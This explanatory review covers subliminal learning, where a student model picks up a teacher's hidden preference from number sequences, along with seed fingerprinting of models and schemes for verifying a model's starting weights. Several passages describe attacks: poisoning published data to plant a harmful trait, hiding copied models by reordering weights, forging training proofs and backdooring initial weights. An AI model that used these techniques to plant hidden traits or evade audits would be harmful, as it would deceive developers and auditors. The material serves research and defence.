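The theorem gives a sufficient condition for transfer, but does not prove that a shared start is necessary. It covers only one small step and does not establish whether the effect will be large enough to notice. The owl experiment departs from the theorem's assumptions, since the student trained on sampled numbers instead of matching the teacher's outputs directly. The teacher had also only received a system prompt, so its weights had not changed and D was zero.

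### The claim that low-rank fine-tuning causes it

Most experiments on open models use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each weight matrix W₀ and trains a small addition to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r) BA

Here α sets the strength of the addition, and the rank r is the number of columns in B and rows in A. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, a rank-8 adapter has 65,536 trainable numbers, 0.4% as many as the matrix itself.

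In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the LoRA rank. They prompted Qwen2.5-7B, an open chat model, to love a particular animal, then fine-tuned copies of the model on 10,000 of the number sequences it produced. For wolves, the share of answers containing the animal's name was 1.0% at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512, against a baseline of 8.9%. The best rank depended on the animal (8 for cats, 64 for eagles), and the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights.

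The prompt mattered as much as the rank. The 50.4% came from students that saw Qwen's default system prompt in both training and testing. With no system prompt in the test, the figure fell to 12.9%. When Nief and colleagues switched the adapter on only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt, they recovered most of the effect for cats and eagles. Switching it on at every other token recovered very little. They concluded that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of LoRA settings and context.

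### The claim that the weights must match

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, offered a reason why teacher and student should need the same weights. A teacher that prefers cats might write different numbers because of accidental connections in its weights, left over from the random start or from features that share the same units. Only a student with the same accidental connections could then link those numbers to cats. If the teacher instead wrote more nines because people say that cats have nine lives, any model trained on ordinary text could pick up the association.

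To test whether learned associations carry the trait, researchers added random noise to the weights of two chat models and used each noisy copy as both teacher and student. If they did, the noise should have disrupted those associations and weakened the transfer. Instead, the shift in preference became 1.9 times as large in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as large in Llama 3.1 8B.

This is good evidence that accidental connections can carry a trait, but it does not test whether they are the only route. For that, the teacher and student would need different noise. Other results suggest that meaning plays some part. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how a teacher with one trait changed the student's preference for 30 related ones. In 75.3% of cases, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could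 raise the student's probability of answering "green" more than that of "emerald". Traits from the same group, such as similar colours, tended to transfer to each other, and the pattern between groups was broadly similar across five models from different families. Purely accidental connections would not be expected to produce that similarity. (In each experiment the teacher and student came from the same checkpoint, so it did not test transfer between models.)

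### Transfer between models with different starts

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, from October 2026, directly tested the effect of different starting weights. The PolyPythias models that should have differed only in their starting weights turned out to share them, so the researchers retrained two models from new random draws. They fine-tuned each teacher to prefer an animal, collected number sequences from it and trained students on 10,000 of them. Control students were trained on numbers from the original model, before it was fine-tuned.

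In the table, a run counts as successful if the student gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did. The gains are in percentage points over the matching control and cover successful runs only. OLMo is another open family of language models.

| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia: same trained model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
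| Pythia: same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Pythia: different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Pythia: both different | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| OLMo: same trained model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| OLMo: same starting weights, different training text | 37% | 2.1 | 13.5 |
| OLMo: different starting weights, same training text | 48% | 3.4 | 14.1 |
| OLMo: both different | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
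| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

Transfer does not require shared starting weights. When both the starting weights and the data order differed, 5,010 Pythia runs succeeded. Randomly relabelling students and controls produced more than 586 successes only 5% of the time, so chance does not explain this result. Shared starting weights made success more than twice as common in Pythia but did not help in OLMo. Sharing the whole trained model helped far more in both families. Transfer between independently trained models was usually weak or undetectable, and the strongest cases in Pythia often came after long training that had also damaged the student's general language ability.

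Simple number frequencies may explain part of the transfer. The researchers replaced the teacher's numbers with random sequences that matched the teacher's only in how often each number came first. When the same model served as teacher and student, these sequences preserved 40–92% of the transfer in Pythia and 5–36% in OLMo. Models trained on similar text might share links between numbers and animals, which would allow transfer without matching weights, but these tests did not examine that.

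A second set of experiments used the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of sampled numbers. The student wrote continuations of ordinary text, the researchers removed those that mentioned animals, and the student was trained to match the teacher's probabilities on the rest. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. This is weaker evidence of hidden transfer than it seems, because the probabilities used for training include the teacher's raised probability for "bear" even where the text never mentions one. In a related version that kept only the teacher's most likely tokens, removing animal names from the comparison eliminated almost all transfer from the 160-million-parameter Pythia to the 410-million-parameter one.

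### Which claims conflict

The three papers that make these claims used different designs:

| Study | Source of the teacher's trait | Models | Student's training | Tested different starts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nief and colleagues | System prompt | Chat models, mainly 4 and 7 billion parameters | LoRA and full fine-tuning | No |
| Hadley and Gultepe | System prompt, or a direction added to the activations | Chat models, 2 and 8 billion | LoRA | No |
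| *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* | Fine-tuning | Base models, mostly 160 million to 1 billion | LoRA and full fine-tuning | Yes |

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* provides a counterexample to the general claim that subliminal learning is a LoRA artefact. It reports transfer in the 160-million-parameter Pythia with all weights trained by plain stochastic gradient descent. But this result comes from a small base model with a fine-tuned teacher, so it does not contradict the narrower finding that the effect vanished in Qwen under the settings of Nief and colleagues. The same reasoning applies to the claim that transfer depends on shared context, since base models picked up the preference without a system prompt or chat markers to link the number task to the animal question.

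Failing to find the effect is weak evidence that it cannot occur. Nief and colleagues did not see it in Llama 3.1, but Hadley and Gultepe, who searched for suitable training settings, got students based on Llama 3.1 8B to name the target animal almost every time. Transfer also depends on how far pre-training has gone. In the small Pythia models, it stayed weak for much of pre-training and then rose sharply, and some checkpoints were better teachers than students. Transfer between two models may therefore fail only because one is a poor teacher or the other a poor student.

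The new results also conflict with Hadley and Gultepe's conclusion that teacher and student must share an initialisation, but not with their noise experiment. They don't contradict Cloud and colleagues' theorem, which didn't rule out other ways of passing on traits. For a developer who trains on another model's output, choosing a student with a different starting point should greatly reduce the risk of picking up hidden traits, but some risk remains. Filtering the text for mentions of a trait is not enough either.

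### What an untrained transformer prefers

Random initial weights also bias a model without any transfer from another model. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, fed sequences of random tokens to untrained transformers and recorded which next token each model gave the highest probability. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, an unbiased model would choose any given token 0.002% of the time. A GPT-2-style model with 1.2 billion parameters chose token number 23,062 for 6.35% of the longest sequences when initialised with seed 42, and token number 20,694 for 10.2% of them with seed 43.

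The activation function starts this bias. ReLU outputs are never negative, so after one random layer the vectors for unrelated inputs already point in a somewhat similar direction. Li and colleagues calculated that their average cosine similarity, which is 0 for unrelated directions and 1 for identical ones, is 1/π, or about 0.32. The near-equal averaging behind rank collapse then strengthens the bias. Over the T tokens in a sequence, the common part survives and the rest mostly cancels, so the similarity between two sequences rises to

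T / (T + π − 1)

For 128 tokens, that is 0.98. The random weights determine the common direction, and the model favours the token that best matches it. Tanh, which is symmetric about zero, produces no such bias.

The formula describes simplified layers. Skip connections weaken the effect, and the average similarity in a complete 12-layer model was 0.46. The bias was also far smaller in a Llama-style model, where the favourite token came first in six to nine of 10,000 sequences.

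Before any training, the output at position i is a near-equal average of i vectors. Its variance is therefore proportional to 1/i, which makes the first token stand out. Li and colleagues argue that this contributes to attention sinks, the tendency of trained models to give the first token a large share of attention regardless of its meaning.

### Tracing a model to its seed

Training changes a model's predictions, but traces of the original bias remain in its internal activations. Li and colleagues use them to test whether two models have a common origin, with a method called SeedPrint:

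1. Feed the same random inputs to both models and record the activations in the last layer.
2. Find the dimensions with the highest average values in each model, and keep those that appear on both lists.
3. For each of these dimensions, measure whether the two models' values rise and fall together across the inputs.
4. Compare these correlations with the ones that two unrelated sets of random numbers give.

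The result is a p-value, the probability of correlations this strong if the models were unrelated. Below 0.01, the test declares a common origin.

Researchers trained small 12-layer models from four seeds on about 10 billion tokens. A statistical test matched each trained model to its own untrained version, with p-values no higher than 0.003. It found no match between models from different seeds, even when they had trained on the same data in the same order. The test still identified a model after further training on children's stories or code, where four earlier methods made several mistakes.

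For larger models, the test linked versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters to the original after fine-tuning on up to 48 billion tokens. All of these versions descend from one pre-trained model, so the result provides little evidence about whether a fully trained 7-billion-parameter model can be traced to its random initial weights. Four seeds are also too few to measure the rate of false matches. Even if the threshold works as intended, comparing one suspect model with 1,000 unrelated ones would produce about ten false matches.

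### What the generated text reveals

Someone who sees only a model's text can learn much less about its starting weights. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) trained three one-billion-parameter models on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order, changing only the starting weights. A classifier trained on up to a million texts from each model identified which model had produced a text 39.9% of the time, against 33.3% for guessing. When the data order also differed, its accuracy was 46.1%. A similar classifier reached 85.0% for six public models from different families, so most of what makes a model's writing recognisable comes from its data and design.

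Models that differed only in their starting weights also became harder to tell apart as Suzuki and colleagues extended training to a trillion tokens. This agrees with the evidence that training can erase the effect of the scale of the starting weights on accuracy.

This does not contradict the SeedPrint results. Training pushes models towards the same predictions on ordinary text but does little to directly shape how their internal activations respond to random inputs, so a trace could last longer in those responses. The amount of training also differed. Li and colleagues matched models to their seeds after about 10 billion tokens, a hundredth as many as in the longest runs by Suzuki and colleagues.

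Even if each text carries only a weak signal, many texts together can identify the model that wrote them. Suppose a classifier picks the right model 40% of the time and each of two wrong ones 30%. Over 1,000 independent texts, the right model would get about 400 votes and the others about 300 each, so the right model would come first more than 99.9% of the time. The investigator would first need a large labelled sample from every candidate.

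### Detecting copies, and the risks

A seed fingerprint is mainly useful for detecting copied models. If someone fine-tunes a published model and presents it as their own, the original developer can compare the two, even if the fine-tuning has changed how the model writes. Unlike proving authorship with a planted backdoor, this requires no advance planning. An auditor could use the same test to check a company's claim that it trained its model from scratch.

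SeedPrint needs access to a model's internal activations, which companies do not normally provide when they offer the model only through an online service. It should also miss a model that a competitor trains from a different random start on the original's answers, because this copies the behaviour but not the weights. A thief may be able to hide a direct copy by reordering its dimensions, because the test matches them by position. An examiner would then have to undo the reordering first, or compare the models' output probabilities on random token sequences.

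Fingerprints could also help attackers, because subliminal transfer is strongest when teacher and student are copies of the same trained model. An attacker who identifies the model behind a product could give their own copy a harmful trait, generate harmless-looking data with it, and publish the data in the hope that the product's developer trains on it. Nief and colleagues note the potential for this kind of data poisoning, but they also found that transfer is weak when prompts do not match, which would make such an attack unreliable.

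## Verifying and protecting the starting weights

A fingerprint can link a trained model to the weights it started from, but it cannot show that those weights were drawn at random as claimed. If the trainer saved the starting weights, a verifier can compare them with the distribution the trainer claims to have used. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) includes this comparison in a scheme for proving that someone trained a model. The trainer hands over checkpoints from the run and a record of the examples used between them. The verifier tests the starting weights and then repeats parts of the training. Without the test, a thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps and claim that the stolen weights were a very lucky random draw.

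### Testing the values

Jia and colleagues use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each layer. It measures

D = max over x of |F_n(x) − F(x)|

where F_n(x) is the share of the layer's n weights that are at most x, and F(x) is the share expected under the claimed distribution. In an honest draw, D exceeds about 1.63/√n only 1% of the time. For a layer with 9,216 weights, that limit is 0.017. If the standard deviation of normally distributed weights is 10% too large, D comes to about 0.023 and the layer usually fails.

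The test detects training very early. At least one layer failed it after seven steps on average in a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, and after a single step in a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100. Both networks' accuracy was still close to chance at that point, and a full run took 78,000 steps.

A verifier that tests 20 independent layers at the 1% level and rejects a network when any layer fails will wrongly reject about 18% of honestly initialised networks. Dividing the significance level by the number of layers keeps this rate to at most 1%. Jia and colleagues recommend a correction only when the layers are not independent, but a correction is also necessary when they are.

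A more serious problem is that D does not depend on the position of each weight. Sorting all the weights in a matrix leaves D unchanged, so checking D would miss the reordering attack of Grosse and colleagues. Averaging each unit's incoming weights would catch that attack. For a unit with 100 inputs, the average normally has a standard deviation of 0.1σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the weights. If the attacker gives the unit only negative weights, the average is about −0.8σ. But an attacker who knows about this test can look for an arrangement that passes it.

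Running more tests would not reliably expose a statistically undetectable backdoor either. In the example with 4,096 inputs and a first layer of 64 units, the best possible test would identify the backdoored model at most 56.25% of the time.

### Binding the weights to a seed

Regenerating the starting weights is a stronger check than testing them. If the trainer discloses the seed and the generator, the verifier can recompute every weight and compare it with the original. A rearranged or specially constructed matrix fails this check, because almost certainly no seed produces it.

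*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) uses this idea in a scheme called Proof-of-Training-Data. The scheme is meant to let customers and regulators check which data a model learned from, even if a dishonest trainer uses more computation on the forgery than on the original run.

Earlier attacks had shown how to forge a Proof-of-Learning. An attacker can choose starting weights that look random but lie close to the finished model, then present the short path between them as a training run. Choi and colleagues point out that statistical tests are too loose to prevent this. Attackers can also design or reorder training examples so that the gradients lead towards the weights they want.

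To stop both attacks, Choi and colleagues compute the seed from the training data:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(d_a) ∘ r)

Here d₁ to d_a are the training examples, ∘ joins strings, and r is a 32-bit number the trainer chooses. H is a cryptographic hash function, which turns any input into a short string that nobody can predict without computing it. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data.

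An attacker has to know the weights before designing examples with particular gradients. But changing even one bit of one example changes the seed, and with it all the starting weights and the data order. The attacker also cannot choose starting weights near the finished model, because the hash function determines them.

Choi and colleagues argue, but do not fully prove, that an attacker would need an impractical number of attempts to find a seed that happens to lead to a chosen final model. They reason that the hidden units could end up in any of an enormous number of orders, and they assume that these reordered solutions lie far apart. The argument fails for linear models, where every starting point leads to much the same solution.

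The verifier also has to check that the trainer followed the data order. Choi and colleagues found that language models temporarily fit the text they have just seen better than other text. The verifier can therefore sample, for example, 100 texts from the segment that the trainer claims to have just used, and measure how much the model's fit to each one improved. If the model had not just trained on that segment, there would be only about a 0.004% chance that at least 70 of the texts improved by more than the median for the whole training set.

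These tests take about 1.3% as much computation as the original training run. The verifier calculates the loss on four samples, each containing 1% as much data as the run, and each calculation takes about a third as much computation as training on the same data (4 × 1% × ⅓ ≈ 1.3%). Repeating suspicious parts of the training takes additional computation.

In experiments on GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, the wider set of checks also exposed records that joined two different runs or contained invented checkpoints. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the checks would miss small additions to the data, which can be enough to plant a backdoor, and small changes to the weights. The scheme does not cover reinforcement learning, where the data do not exist in advance. It also requires the trainer to show the data, code and weights to the verifier.

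### Trying many seeds

A trainer who cannot alter the random draw of starting weights can still try many seeds and choose among the results. Varying r gives 4.3 billion possible seeds for each dataset, and adding a comma to one document gives another 4.3 billion. Seed commitment, which usually means publishing a hash of the seed before training, has the same weakness. It stops the trainer from changing the seed later, but not from trying thousands of seeds before committing to one.

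A trainer who tries 3,000 seeds has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of finding a property that occurs once in 1,000 draws.

How long this search takes depends on when the property can be detected. Generating a small network's starting weights takes a fraction of a second, so a trainer can easily search for an unusual first layer. Finding a property that appears only after training would take 3,000 training runs by the same method. Seed selection is therefore a more realistic threat for small models and short fine-tuning runs than for large-scale pre-training.

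Choosing the seed is not a practical way to plant the backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues. In their construction, the trainer builds the weights around a secret pattern, which a fixed generator does not allow. In the 64-unit example, there is about a 1 in 10⁷⁰ chance that ordinary random weights reduce a given pattern's effect on every unit to less than a tenth of its typical size.

### Sharing control of the seed

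The trainer loses the freedom to choose if the verifier contributes to the seed. A standard cryptographic procedure works as follows:

1. The trainer picks a random number a and publishes a hash of it, mixed with extra random digits so that nobody can guess a.
2. The verifier picks a random number b and sends it to the trainer.
3. The trainer reveals a and the extra digits, and the verifier checks them against the hash.
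4. Both compute the seed as a hash of a and b.

The trainer fixes a before seeing b, and the verifier chooses b without knowing a. The seed is therefore unpredictable if at least one of them picks at random and they do not collude.

However, the trainer learns the seed before the verifier does and may refuse to reveal a if the result is unfavourable. If the verifier allows a restart after each refusal, 3,000 restarts give the trainer the same choice as before. The verifier therefore has to count refusals or treat them as failures.

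A public random source, which publishes unpredictable numbers at fixed times, can take the verifier's place. The trainer registers the code and data and commits to using, for example, the number published at noon the next day as the seed. Anyone can check the seed later, even if no verifier was involved at the start. But a trainer could register 3,000 slightly different plans and present only the best one, so auditors have to see all the registrations.

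An unbiased seed protects only the random draw of the starting weights. The trainer can still poison the data, alter the weights during training or choose an initialisation distribution that makes the model train badly. They can also show the verifier the agreed starting weights and secretly train from others. To rule that out, the verifier needs evidence that the finished model was trained from the agreed weights.

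### Why exact re-runs fail

Repeating the training could provide that evidence, but two machines rarely produce exactly the same result. Different processors add numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, for example, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. These small differences grow during training.

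Jia and colleagues repeated a full ResNet-20 training run with the same starting weights and data order. The final weights of the two runs were 96% as far apart as those of independently trained networks. PyTorch's deterministic settings reduced this to 57% but slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point. For ResNet-50, these settings did not reduce the difference.

Kwok and colleagues showed in their perturbation experiments that exact repetition is possible on a single system. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) notes that exact repetition is generally not guaranteed across different GPU designs, so a verifier may need the same equipment as the trainer.

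Jia and colleagues addressed this by having the verifier check short segments of training. The verifier starts from one of the trainer's checkpoints, repeats the training up to the next one, and accepts the segment if the two results are close enough. After a single step, the difference was about 0.1% of the distance between independently trained networks. It also stayed well below that distance when checkpoints were one epoch apart, and many developers already save them that often.

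Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) report in *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* that attackers have exploited the margin for error and evaded Jia and colleagues' rule of checking the largest weight changes. Zhao and colleagues propose assigning the trainer's seeds and checking random segments of training instead, with rewards and penalties that make cheating unprofitable. This can deter a trainer who would cheat to save computation, but a saboteur may accept the penalty. The scheme still needs a small margin for error when machines round differently.

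Random checks work best against widespread cheating. If the trainer falsified one segment out of 100, rerunning ten segments chosen at random has only a 10% chance of catching it.

### Controlling the rounding

If every machine rounds in the same way, the verifier can demand an exact match. *Verde* (2025) introduced RepOps, a software library that performs calculations in a fixed order on all supported hardware. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) used it to train a language model with 1.61 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens at Gensyn, the company that develops the library. The random number generator computes each value directly from the seed and the value's position, so every device draws the same starting weights. Anyone can repeat a training step on an ordinary computer and compare the result with a published hash.

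The run was about five times slower than optimised PyTorch on the same 48 GPUs. Partly because of this slowdown, Donaghy and colleagues trained Open-1B on a tenth as much data as was used for OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model. Open-1B averaged 50.1 on a set of ten tasks, against 61.5 for OLMo 2 1B.

Checking the whole run also takes a lot of computation, because there were 80,957 steps. A typical step took 28 seconds on 48 GPUs, equivalent to about 22 minutes on a single GPU. Donaghy and colleagues therefore want many auditors to share the work. If the auditors chose steps at random, they would need about 960,000 replays on average to cover every step, so they would do better to coordinate.

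Open-1B was trained with the seed 42. An audit can confirm that the run used this seed, but not that the developers tried no others. Because 42 is such a common choice, it is less likely that they searched for a particular seed, although a developer could also search by keeping the seed fixed and varying the data or settings. If an auditor repeats the training and checks for an exact match, undisclosed training data would cause a mismatch, but a backdoor hidden in the published data would not.

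*Hawkeye* (2026) describes a way to avoid slowing down training. The trainer uses a GPU as usual, and the verifier reproduces its rounding on a CPU. This worked every time for multiplications of 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, provided the verifier knew which GPU the trainer had used. Matrix multiplication is the main operation in training but not the only one, so this does not yet show that a verifier can reproduce a whole run.

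### Cryptographic proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof could show that a trainer followed the agreed procedure without revealing the data or weights. The verifier would not have to repeat any training. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes proofs of training as still at the prototype stage and much harder than proofs of a model's individual outputs.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a proving time of about 15 minutes per training step for Kaizen, an earlier system tested on the image classifier VGG-11. At that rate, proving a run of 78,000 steps would take more than two years. The paper's own method took 131 seconds for the main operations of a language model with 13 billion parameters. It is faster because it proves only how well a finished model scores on texts the auditor chooses. It therefore provides no evidence about the starting weights.

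Fine-tuning may be easier to prove because it can involve far fewer trainable weights. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) claim in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* that they can prove LoRA fine-tuning from a public starting point in 17 to 31 seconds per step. If independent tests confirm this, a developer could prove that they started from the published weights rather than an altered copy. This would not show that the published weights were safe. Jia and colleagues therefore require a separate proof for any pre-trained starting point, and for each earlier model in the chain.

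### Cheaper measures

Many developers mainly need to protect their own training, not convince an outsider. They have simpler options, each suited to different threats:

| Measure | Threat it reduces | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Redraw or shuffle the weights before training, using a trusted generator | Reordered or specially constructed starting weights | Tampering during or after training |
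| Train with several seeds | A bad draw that lowers accuracy | Hidden backdoors, or a tampered library that affects every run |
| Take a majority vote among separately trained models | A backdoor in a minority of them | Flaws that they all share |
| Train further with large steps and weight decay | Starting points that generalise badly | Backdoors designed to survive training |
| Let users in federated learning compare hashes of the weights they receive | A server that sends special weights to one user | Harmful weights sent to everyone |

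Redrawing the starting weights offers the most protection for the least effort when training from scratch, because it takes almost no time and does not require detecting the attack. Shuffling has to move individual weights within a layer, not whole units with all their connections. Neither method works on a pre-trained model, because both would destroy what it has learned.

If five models vote, a backdoor has to work in at least three of them to control the result. Averaging their numerical outputs is less safe, since one model with an extreme output can outweigh the other four. Both approaches require training and running five models, and both fail if the attacker can tamper with most of them.

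Further training is less dependable against backdoors. It can repair a bad starting point, as Liu and colleagues' experiments showed, but large steps may erase useful pre-training. Small steps preserve more of what the model has learned, including any unwanted behaviour.

### Use in practice

Donaghy and colleagues describe Open-1B as the first fully auditable open-source language model. Its developer made the starting weights and every later step open to checking, although the evidence comes from the company that sells the approach. It is unclear whether any large commercial developer commits to its seeds in advance, or whether any regulator asks for such evidence. Choi and colleagues suggest that regulators could use such evidence to catch developers who secretly start from an earlier model to hide how much computation they used.

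PolyPythias took a much simpler precaution by publishing checkpoints from before training began, which later allowed others to discover the three mislabelled models. Any developer can make the same check possible by saving the starting weights and publishing their hash, the seed and the software version before training.
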